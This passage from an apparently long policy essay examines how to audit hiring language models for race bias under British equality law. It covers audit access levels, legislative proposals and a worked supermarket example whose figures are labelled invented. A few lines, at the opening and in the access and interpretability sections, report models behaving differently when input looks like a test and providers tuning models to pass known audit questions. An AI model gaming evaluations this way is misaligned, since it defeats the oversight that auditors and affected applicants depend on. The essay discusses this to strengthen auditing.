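A model may also behave differently when its input looks like a test, so a good result in an obvious test is weaker evidence than good behaviour in ordinary use.

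### When the provider updates the model

An employer's evidence can go out of date even when the employer keeps its own instructions the same, because the provider can change the model. The next table shows some of Gao and colleagues' results. A positive figure means the model favoured white names, and a negative one means it favoured Black names.

| Model | Released | Gap by race (points) |
|---|---|---|
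| OpenAI GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 |
| OpenAI GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 |
| OpenAI GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (not significant) |
| Meta Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 |
| Meta Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | −0.16 (not significant) |

An employer that tested GPT-3.5-turbo and corrected for its preference for white names would have made matters worse by applying the same correction to GPT-4o-mini. The two Meta models came out only four months apart, but they differ greatly in size, so their results show the effect of switching models, not of an update alone. New York accepts an audit up to a year old, and an employer could change models more than once in that time.

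*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) argues that writing dozens of matched CVs for each type of job, every time a company retrains its model, is too much work at the pace companies release software. This objection is weaker if the employer can reuse its CVs. Gao and colleagues wrote one set of applications and gave it to all 14 models. But if an employer reuses a public set for years, a provider may adjust its model to do well on that set.

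### What auditors can learn from different kinds of access

Most employers can only send text to a language model and read what comes back. Providers usually keep the rest secret for commercial reasons, as NEC did with its training data. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this black-box access from three other kinds. The last column of the table applies these categories to hiring.

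| Access | What the auditor can use | What it could show about hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers to the auditor's questions | Whether the model treats matched applicants differently in the set-up tested |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each answer | Whether a name moves an applicant closer to rejection without changing the decision |
| White-box | All the model's numbers and calculations, and the ability to change them | Whether the model detects race, and whether removing that information changes its decisions |
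| Outside-the-box | Training data, documents and the provider's own tests | Where a bias may have come from, and what the provider knew |

Casper and colleagues argue that queries can reveal failures but cannot prove their absence, because nobody can try every input. A model might treat most applicants equally but disadvantage Black women returning from a career break when the job involves night shifts. A test would find this only if it included that combination. The researchers also warn that a provider that knows which questions an auditor will ask can make the model answer them well without fixing the underlying fault.

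Their argument is strongest for rare failures. Queries can put a fairly precise upper limit on an average difference across a defined set of applications. After adding extra tests, Vohra and Ravikiran concluded that any ranking penalty for Black applicants in their hiring test was no more than about 0.05 places in a list of four. In lending and medical treatment, they could not rule out a penalty of the size they were looking for. The hiring limit applies only to the kinds of applications they used, which were based on 12 profiles for each type of decision. An employer with few real applicants can avoid New York's small-sample problem by making thousands of matched pairs, but pairs made from the same 12 CVs would still cover only 12 careers.

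Arcuschin and colleagues have also weakened the objection that black-box tests find only the biases auditors already suspect. Their software discovered, for example, that one model favoured Spanish speakers for a job that did not require Spanish. The software can still miss biases that are not suggested by the model it uses to generate ideas for testing.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum for an audit because it at least provides evidence about the particular system in use. The provider's documents alone would not, since they might accurately describe a test of the model with a simple prompt while the employer uses a prompt that produces a gap of 9 points.

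An auditor with white-box access can learn things about a model that queries would not reveal. Casper and colleagues give the example of checking whether a model panders to its users' politics. If nothing in the model's calculations distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones, that is strong evidence that it doesn't. An auditor is unlikely to find similar evidence about race in hiring, because models readily infer race from CVs. The auditor would have to change the model's internal information about race and check whether its decisions changed, as Karvonen and Marks did.

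Providers worry that auditors with this much access could leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors either test the model remotely, without copying it, or work on the provider's premises under confidentiality agreements, as financial auditors and nuclear inspectors do. These arrangements seem practical for a government body or a large audit firm, but a supermarket probably lacks the bargaining power to obtain them and the staff to use them.

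### How far researchers can explain a model

Even an auditor with full access to a model cannot yet explain it completely. Interpretability is the study of models' internal workings, and two leading teams in the field have moved away from trying to explain models fully. One of them, Google DeepMind's, announced in December 2025 that it had shifted from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to more practical problems (Smith and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

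Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, dated 3 December 2026. The team used to aim at a full understanding of models' mechanisms but now concentrated on work likely to improve safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that people may learn less from models' outputs and written reasoning as models become more capable, because more of the work happens without appearing in the text. Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If this continues, hiring models' explanations will become even weaker evidence.

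The interpretability company Goodfire was more hopeful, arguing in 2026 that the individual units inside language models were easier to understand than many people had assumed. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a LessWrong post, praised this work but pointed out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the techniques apply to those companies' unpublished designs. Many employers use models built on these designs.

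An auditor also has to guard against explanations that merely look convincing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after an experiment in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent signs of a response because they had not corrected their statistics. Several interpretability methods can similarly produce plausible explanations of networks that have random weights and have learned nothing. Karvonen and Marks's correction is more persuasive than such explanations because they changed the model and measured the effect on its decisions. But when they tried to use the model's internal information to predict which instructions against bias would fail, their results were inconsistent.

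### Why a model can be easier to audit than a person

People's decisions are also hard to explain. A recruiter who prefers white names may believe that she is choosing the better CVs. Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, argue that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect than it is in human decisions, provided the law requires organisations to keep the necessary records and let others examine them. They also recognise that an algorithm can learn from biased data and that its results are very sensitive to its builders' choices.

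The paired test supports their argument. A recruiter who received the same CV twice under different names would probably recognise it. Kline and his colleagues had to send tens of thousands of applications to real employers, and even then they learned only about companies, not individual recruiters. Gao and colleagues obtained more than 670,000 decisions on race from 14 models and could compare each one with its counterpart. A tester can also change one sentence of the prompt, rerun the test and see what difference it makes.

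An auditor who has the supermarket's prompt and permission to use the same version of the model can measure direct discrimination more precisely than the Commission for Racial Equality could with human officials. The advantage disappears if the provider withdraws that version or the supermarket has not kept the prompt. It is also smaller for indirect discrimination, because the auditor still needs to know how the model treated real applicants from different groups.

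Kleinberg and colleagues describe the regulation of discrimination as a problem of attribution, in which investigators must work out which part of a process caused a difference. They had in mind algorithms built for a particular decision, whose builders choose the outcome to predict, the information to use and the past cases to learn from. A supermarket that uses a general language model makes few of these choices, but it does choose the model, write the instructions, and decide how many applicants to interview and whether a person reviews the rejections. Its managers can explain and answer questions about these choices, as the Department of Health's officials had to. For example, they could explain why they told the model to accept only the top 10 per cent, even if nobody could explain why that instruction made it favour some names over others.

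## Extending the duty to private deployers: proposals and a worked example

A supermarket that screens job applicants with a language model can test the model and explain how it chose and instructed it, but British law does not specifically require either. Since 2020 a government advisory body, a research charity, the trade unions and a Liberal Democrat peer have proposed ways to make organisations produce this kind of evidence. By December 2026 Parliament had passed none of the laws they wanted. But private employers in Britain had acquired a positive duty on sexual harassment, which weakens the argument that such duties suit only public bodies.

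### Proposals for public bodies

In 2018 the government asked the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, its advisory body on data and AI, to investigate bias in algorithms. The centre's *Review into Bias in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) recommended a narrow duty requiring public bodies to publish information about any algorithm that significantly influenced important decisions about people, including what they had done to ensure fair treatment. For private companies, it recommended clearer guidance on the Equality Act. It left enforcement to existing regulators.

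This led to the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a form on which public bodies describe their algorithms. The minister Lord Leong told the Lords in February 2025 that the standard was now mandatory for government departments (Hansard, 2025). He admitted that progress had been slow, but said departments had published 24 records since December. Earlier in the debate, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones had complained that the standard did not require impact assessments or cover police forces.

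His own bill would have gone much further. UK Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill [HL]*, introduced in September 2024, applied to public authorities in England and Wales. Before using a system to make or inform decisions about people, an authority would have had to complete an impact assessment, including a "mandatory bias assessment" and independent scrutiny of the system's accuracy. It would have had to publish the assessment within 30 days of knowing the results and keep, for five years, logs showing whether officials followed each recommendation. Outsiders could have used such logs to check whether human review corrected the software's mistakes.

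Clause 8 prohibited an authority from using a system if contracts, technical measures or intellectual property rights prevented effective assessment. Under this rule, South Wales Police would have had to either negotiate enough access to test NEC's software or find another supplier. The bill was weaker on enforcement. People could challenge decisions through an independent dispute service, but no regulator could fine an authority for a poor assessment.

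The Earl of Effingham, speaking for the Conservatives, objected that reassessing every update would be difficult because systems "often change daily". He misdescribed the clause, which required a new assessment only when a system's functionality or scope changed. That trigger is too narrow to catch bias, because a provider can replace a language model with a newer one that does the same job but favours different applicants. Effingham suggested that public bodies should instead have due regard to five general principles, including fairness. They could comply by considering fairness and changing nothing, which was the main weakness of the race duty.

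Computer Weekly's *Lords debate government approach to automated decision-making* reports that the government also had "reservations" because it thought the transparency standard and its planned data reforms were sufficient. The Lords passed the bill on 7 February 2025. Westminster Brief's page on the bill shows that it got no further than its first reading in the Commons, a formality without a debate. The parliamentary session ended on 29 April 2026 (Hansard, 2026), and unfinished bills normally fall at the end of a session.

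### Proposals for private employers

The Institute for the Future of Work, a research charity, came closest to proposing an equality duty for private companies. Its proposal, *An Accountability for Algorithms Act* (2020), would require providers and deployers to evaluate a system's effects on equality before and throughout its use, then make reasonable adjustments to eliminate unlawful discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. This is stronger than a duty to have due regard because it requires action.

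Companies would disclose summaries of their assessments. A new forum of regulators could demand the full versions and suspend a system while it investigated. Trade unions and campaign groups would have a right to know how an employer's use of data affected equality, so a rejected applicant would not have to uncover a pattern of discrimination alone. The proposal leaves the details of the tests to later guidance, and no government has introduced such an Act.

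In April 2024, the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British trade unions, published a complete draft law, Allen and Masters's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill*. It would require employers to assess the risks of an AI system before using it for significant decisions about workers or jobseekers, and again at least every 12 months. The later assessments would have to examine how the decisions had affected people with different protected characteristics.

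The employer would have to share these assessments with its staff. Jobseekers could consult a register of the employer's AI systems, but it would show only the existence and date of an assessment. A rejected applicant could therefore learn that the supermarket had assessed its program, but not the results. The applicant could complain to an employment tribunal about a missing or inadequate assessment, and the employer would have to prove that it had complied. Regulators could also ask to see the assessment.

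In a discrimination claim, the employer would have to prove that its AI system did not discriminate. If it couldn't, it could still defend itself by showing that it had audited every stage of the system's development, had introduced safeguards, and had not created or modified the system. But few employers could audit how a provider acquired its training data, and a supermarket that rewrote a model's instructions to correct a bias might count as having modified the system and so lose the defence.

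The draft had no government backing when the TUC published it, according to Linklaters' *What might AI regulation in the UK workplace look like*, and it remains a draft. IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* notes that the government's May 2026 programme contained no AI bill.

Pressure for such a duty has since grown. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published in September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights complained that powerful developers could pass liability to deployers who were less able to identify risks. The committee's announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks posed by AI* (2026), calls for due diligence duties on everyone in the supply chain, graded by role and the seriousness of the risk. A single AI regulator would enforce them. The government's response was due by 14 November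 but had not appeared by 17 November.

### Positive duties that already bind private employers

Since October 2024 every employer in Britain has had to take reasonable steps to prevent sexual harassment of its workers. An employer can breach this duty before anyone has been harassed, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission can then take enforcement action. A worker cannot sue over the breach alone, but if a harassment claim succeeds, the tribunal can increase the compensation by up to 25 per cent. In October 2026 the Employment Rights Act 2025 raised the standard from "reasonable steps" to "all reasonable steps". The Act also lets ministers specify some of those steps, including assessments and published plans.

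Australia's duty is broader. Employers must take "reasonable and proportionate measures" to eliminate sex discrimination and sexual harassment at work as far as possible. Whether a measure is reasonable depends partly on its cost and on the size and resources of the business. The duty began in December 2022, and a year later the Australian Human Rights Commission gained the power to investigate suspected breaches, issue compliance notices and ask a court to enforce them. In 2025 the commission recommended adding civil penalties.

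There is little evidence yet that either duty has reduced harassment. Complaint counts are a poor measure, because a workplace that handles complaints better may receive more of them. Repeated surveys of workers' experiences over several years would be more informative.

The evidence is better for a simpler duty. Since 2017 British employers with at least 250 staff have had to publish their gender pay gap every year using standard measures. The economist Jack Blundell compared employers on either side of that threshold and found that the law narrowed the gap by 1.6 percentage points. Researchers never made such a comparison for the race duty. But the gap narrowed mainly because men's pay was lower than it would otherwise have been, and women gained little. Employers that had to publish impact ratios might likewise improve them by interviewing fewer white applicants, so a regulator would need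 to see the selection rates as well as the ratios.

Employers also submit their pay figures to a government website, where anyone can check whether a company has reported. New York has no equivalent website for its bias audits.

### Turning the 2001 Order into a deployer's duty

These laws show that Parliament can make private employers prevent discrimination and publish figures. The next table adapts the requirements that the 2001 Order and the 2000 Act placed on public bodies. The last column lists the additional requirements for a model.

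| Duty on public bodies | Equivalent for a deployer | Addition for a model |
|---|---|---|
| List the functions and policies relevant to race equality | List every system that scores, ranks or filters people | Record the version, instructions and cut-off score |
| Plan how to assess proposed policies | Test the system for bias before using it | Secure access and the provider's own test results by contract |
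| Plan how to monitor for adverse impact | Count applications and selections by group | Retest after any update or change of instructions |
| Plan how to publish the results | Publish selection rates and sample sizes every year | State which version produced each result |
| Train staff in the duties | Train the people who buy the system and use its results | Explain which changes require a new test |
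| Review the list at least every three years | Review it at least once a year | Add new systems and versions before using them |
| Answer a compliance notice | Answer a notice from the equality regulator, with a fine for ignoring it | Let the regulator rerun the tests |
| No equivalent | Record what it did about each bad result | Test again after the correction |

The Order mostly required public bodies to publish their arrangements for assessment and monitoring. A new duty should require deployers to carry out the tests, as the Order required of schools. The list of systems should include every one that produces a score or ranking, as Wright and colleagues propose for New York, so that deployers cannot exempt themselves.

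The contract has to secure access because the deployer loses most of its bargaining power once it has paid. The provider should agree to give notice of updates, keep the old version available for a few months, and allow the deployer and regulator to run tests. A supermarket might not be able to get these terms from a large provider on its own. If the law prohibited every deployer from buying without them, the provider would have a reason to offer them.

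The last row needs a definition of a bad result, which could be an impact ratio below 0.8 or a gap unlikely to be due to chance. Either would oblige the deployer to investigate, and then to correct the system or explain in writing why the difference is justified. Neither would automatically prohibit the system, so the deployer of a fair tool that failed by chance in a small sample could explain the result rather than withdraw the tool. The legal standard could be "all reasonable steps", which employers already have to meet on harassment and which is harder to satisfy by considering a problem without acting on it.

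### The supermarket's evidence file

The Equality and Human Rights Commission published guidance in 2022 on how public bodies should meet the equality duty when they use AI. Under the guidance, public bodies should find out what AI they use, consider its effects on equality before they buy or build a system, and monitor those effects afterwards. These steps are a sensible starting point for a private employer. But the guidance does not prescribe a statistical test, so two organisations could both follow it and produce evidence that is not comparable.

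Suppose the supermarket buys a CV-screening model for shop-floor jobs. The model gives each applicant a score out of 100, and managers interview everyone who scores at least 70. All the figures that follow are invented. The file begins with these entries:

- **System:** version 4.2 of the provider's model, with a copy of the supermarket's instructions and the cut-off of 70. The head of recruitment is responsible for it.
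- **Contract:** the provider gives 30 days' notice of updates, keeps each old version available for six months, and permits testing by the supermarket and the regulator.
- **Provider's evidence:** a report showing no significant difference by race or sex, using the provider's standard instructions.

The provider's report does not cover the supermarket's own instructions, so the supermarket runs the model on the previous year's applications, without affecting the applicants. It later counts selections every three months. The table shows the results for Black and white applicants. The full file would also include results for other ethnic groups, for each sex, for combinations such as Black women, and for people who did not state their ethnicity.

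| Test | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past applications, first instructions | 1,320 of 6,000 (22%) | 192 of 1,200 (16%) | 0.73 |
| Same applications, corrected instructions | 1,260 of 6,000 (21%) | 228 of 1,200 (19%) | 0.90 |
| First three months of use, version 4.2 | 315 of 1,500 (21%) | 57 of 300 (19%) | 0.90 |
| Next three months, version 4.3 | 330 of 1,500 (22%) | 45 of 300 (15%) | 0.68 |
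| The same 1,800 applications, rerun on version 4.2 | 318 of 1,500 (21.2%) | 57 of 300 (19%) | 0.90 |

The first test produces a ratio of 0.73. The recruitment team finds a sentence in its instructions telling the model to prefer applicants who have worked for a national retail chain. Black applicants are less likely to have done so. Store managers have no evidence that people with this experience do the job better, so the team deletes the sentence for all applicants, and the ratio rises to 0.90.

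The team also runs a paired name test on 4,000 of the CVs. In 128 pairs the model selects only the white-named applicant, and in 118 only the Black-named one. The difference is 10 pairs, or 0.25 percentage points. Allowing for chance, the true effect is probably between an advantage of about 1 point for white names and an advantage of about half a point for Black names.

Three months after the supermarket starts using the model, the provider replaces version 4.2 with version 4.3. The team repeats the name test but not the test on past applications, finds no problem, and accepts the update. At the end of the next quarter, the monitoring shows a ratio of 0.68.

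The team returns to version 4.2 and runs all 1,800 applications from that quarter through it. Version 4.2 selects 34 people whom version 4.3 had rejected, 16 of them Black and 18 white. The supermarket offers all 34 an interview, regardless of race, which avoids the objection that correcting a bias against one group means discriminating against another. The file records the date of each step, who approved it, and a new rule that the team must run every update on past applications before accepting it.

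### What a regulator could learn from the file

A regulator could conclude that the supermarket had tested the version it was using, with its real instructions, and had corrected the first bad result before the model affected anyone. The regulator could also see the mistake over the update and how long the supermarket took to notice it.

The file gives good evidence that version 4.3 treated Black applicants differently from version 4.2. The quarterly figures alone would not show this. If both versions behaved in the same way, chance would produce a gap of 7 points in one quarter and 2 in the other, or a larger change, about one time in seven. But the rerun compares the same applicants. Sixteen Black applicants passed only under version 4.2, and four passed only under version 4.3. McNemar's test, which Gao and colleagues used on language models, gives:

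χ² = (|16 − 4| − 1)² ÷ (16 + 4) = 121 ÷ 20 ≈ 6.1

This is above 3.84, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The supermarket could get this evidence only because the contract had kept the old version available.

The regulator could not conclude that version 4.2 was fair. The remaining 2-point gap among the past applications could easily be due to chance, but a real disadvantage of several points could also produce it. Several more quarters of data would narrow the range of plausible disadvantages.

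The file also would not establish that the supermarket had broken discrimination law. A large gap in selection rates is evidence of indirect discrimination, but a tribunal would also have to consider whether the supermarket could justify it. Justifying it would be difficult here, since nobody can say what version 4.3 penalised. The name test makes direct discrimination through names unlikely, but other details in a CV can reveal an applicant's race.

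The file also doesn't include interview results, so it wouldn't show whether managers turn down more Black applicants in person, as they might. Nobody knows whether the people the model rejected would have done the job well. The supermarket could learn something about this by interviewing a small random sample of them without telling managers which applicants they are.

Finally, the regulator would have to decide whether to believe the file, since the supermarket might have left out a test or changed a figure. Inventing results would be much riskier if the regulator could choose 500 of the stored applications and run them through the model independently. The regulator would still learn nothing about warehouse jobs or the next version of the model.

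### Cost, duplication and auditors

The supermarket can afford this work, but a shop with 40 applicants a year may not be able to. A test that costs £20,000 comes to £2 for each of 10,000 applicants, or £500 for each of 40. The small shop would also learn very little from counting its own results. The TUC's draft would let ministers exempt employers with fewer than ten staff from the duties, or relax the duties for them, and the 2001 Order required more monitoring from bodies with at least 150 staff.

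The number of people a deployer assesses each year would be a better basis for a threshold than its number of staff, since a small recruitment agency can screen thousands of people. A deployer below the threshold could list its system, keep the provider's report, use the settings the provider had tested, and send its totals to the regulator. The regulator could combine the totals from many small deployers while still checking for unusual results at individual ones.

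Large companies can fairly object that much of the testing would be wasted, because hundreds of them would be testing the same product. The provider should run the common tests once and give every customer the results, which fits the human rights committee's view that responsibility belongs with whoever is best able to prevent harm. Each deployer would then need to test only what it had changed, such as the instructions, the cut-off or the type of job. In the example, the provider's report was accurate but did not show the problem, because the supermarket had written the sentence that caused it.

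A shortage of auditors is a stronger objection to New York's approach than to this one. In *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology counted 524 firms offering some form of AI assurance in Britain, only 84 of which specialised in it. Britain has roughly 8,000 private businesses with at least 250 staff. If each needed an outside audit every year, each specialist firm would have to do about 95, and many would probably do them badly. If deployers tested their own systems and auditors checked a random 5 per cent, each specialist firm would do about five.

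Random checks would work only if the regulator could afford them and punished false or missing evidence. The Commission for Racial Equality had far too few staff to examine every public authority, and the Department of Health's schemes remained defective for five years. A new duty without money for enforcement would probably produce similarly defective paperwork. Fees for registering high-volume systems could fund some of the checks.

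### Whether private firms should owe what public bodies owe

Public bodies spend taxpayers' money and exercise powers that people cannot escape. Someone who dislikes a supermarket's recruitment process can apply to another one, but nobody can choose a different police force or benefits department. So it is reasonable to expect public bodies to promote equality and good relations between groups as well as avoid discrimination. A private company's responsibility for good relations in its town is much less obvious, and a court would struggle to decide whether the company had done enough.

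Being able to apply to other employers helps applicants less if many of those employers use the same software, as in *Mobley*. A biased model can then shut someone out of much of the job market, although no single employer has anything like the power of the state.

The duty in the table would also require less of a private company than section 149 requires of a public body. The law already forbids private employers to discriminate, directly or indirectly. The duty would make them check whether their software discriminates and act on what they find. It would not require them to pursue equality of opportunity in general or to hire in proportion to the population.

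Companies can fairly ask to keep some of the evidence confidential. Publishing the model's instructions could help applicants tailor their CVs to it, and a provider's design may be valuable to its competitors. Neither concern applies to selection rates, sample sizes, the version tested or what the company did about a bad result. The regulator could see the rest in private.
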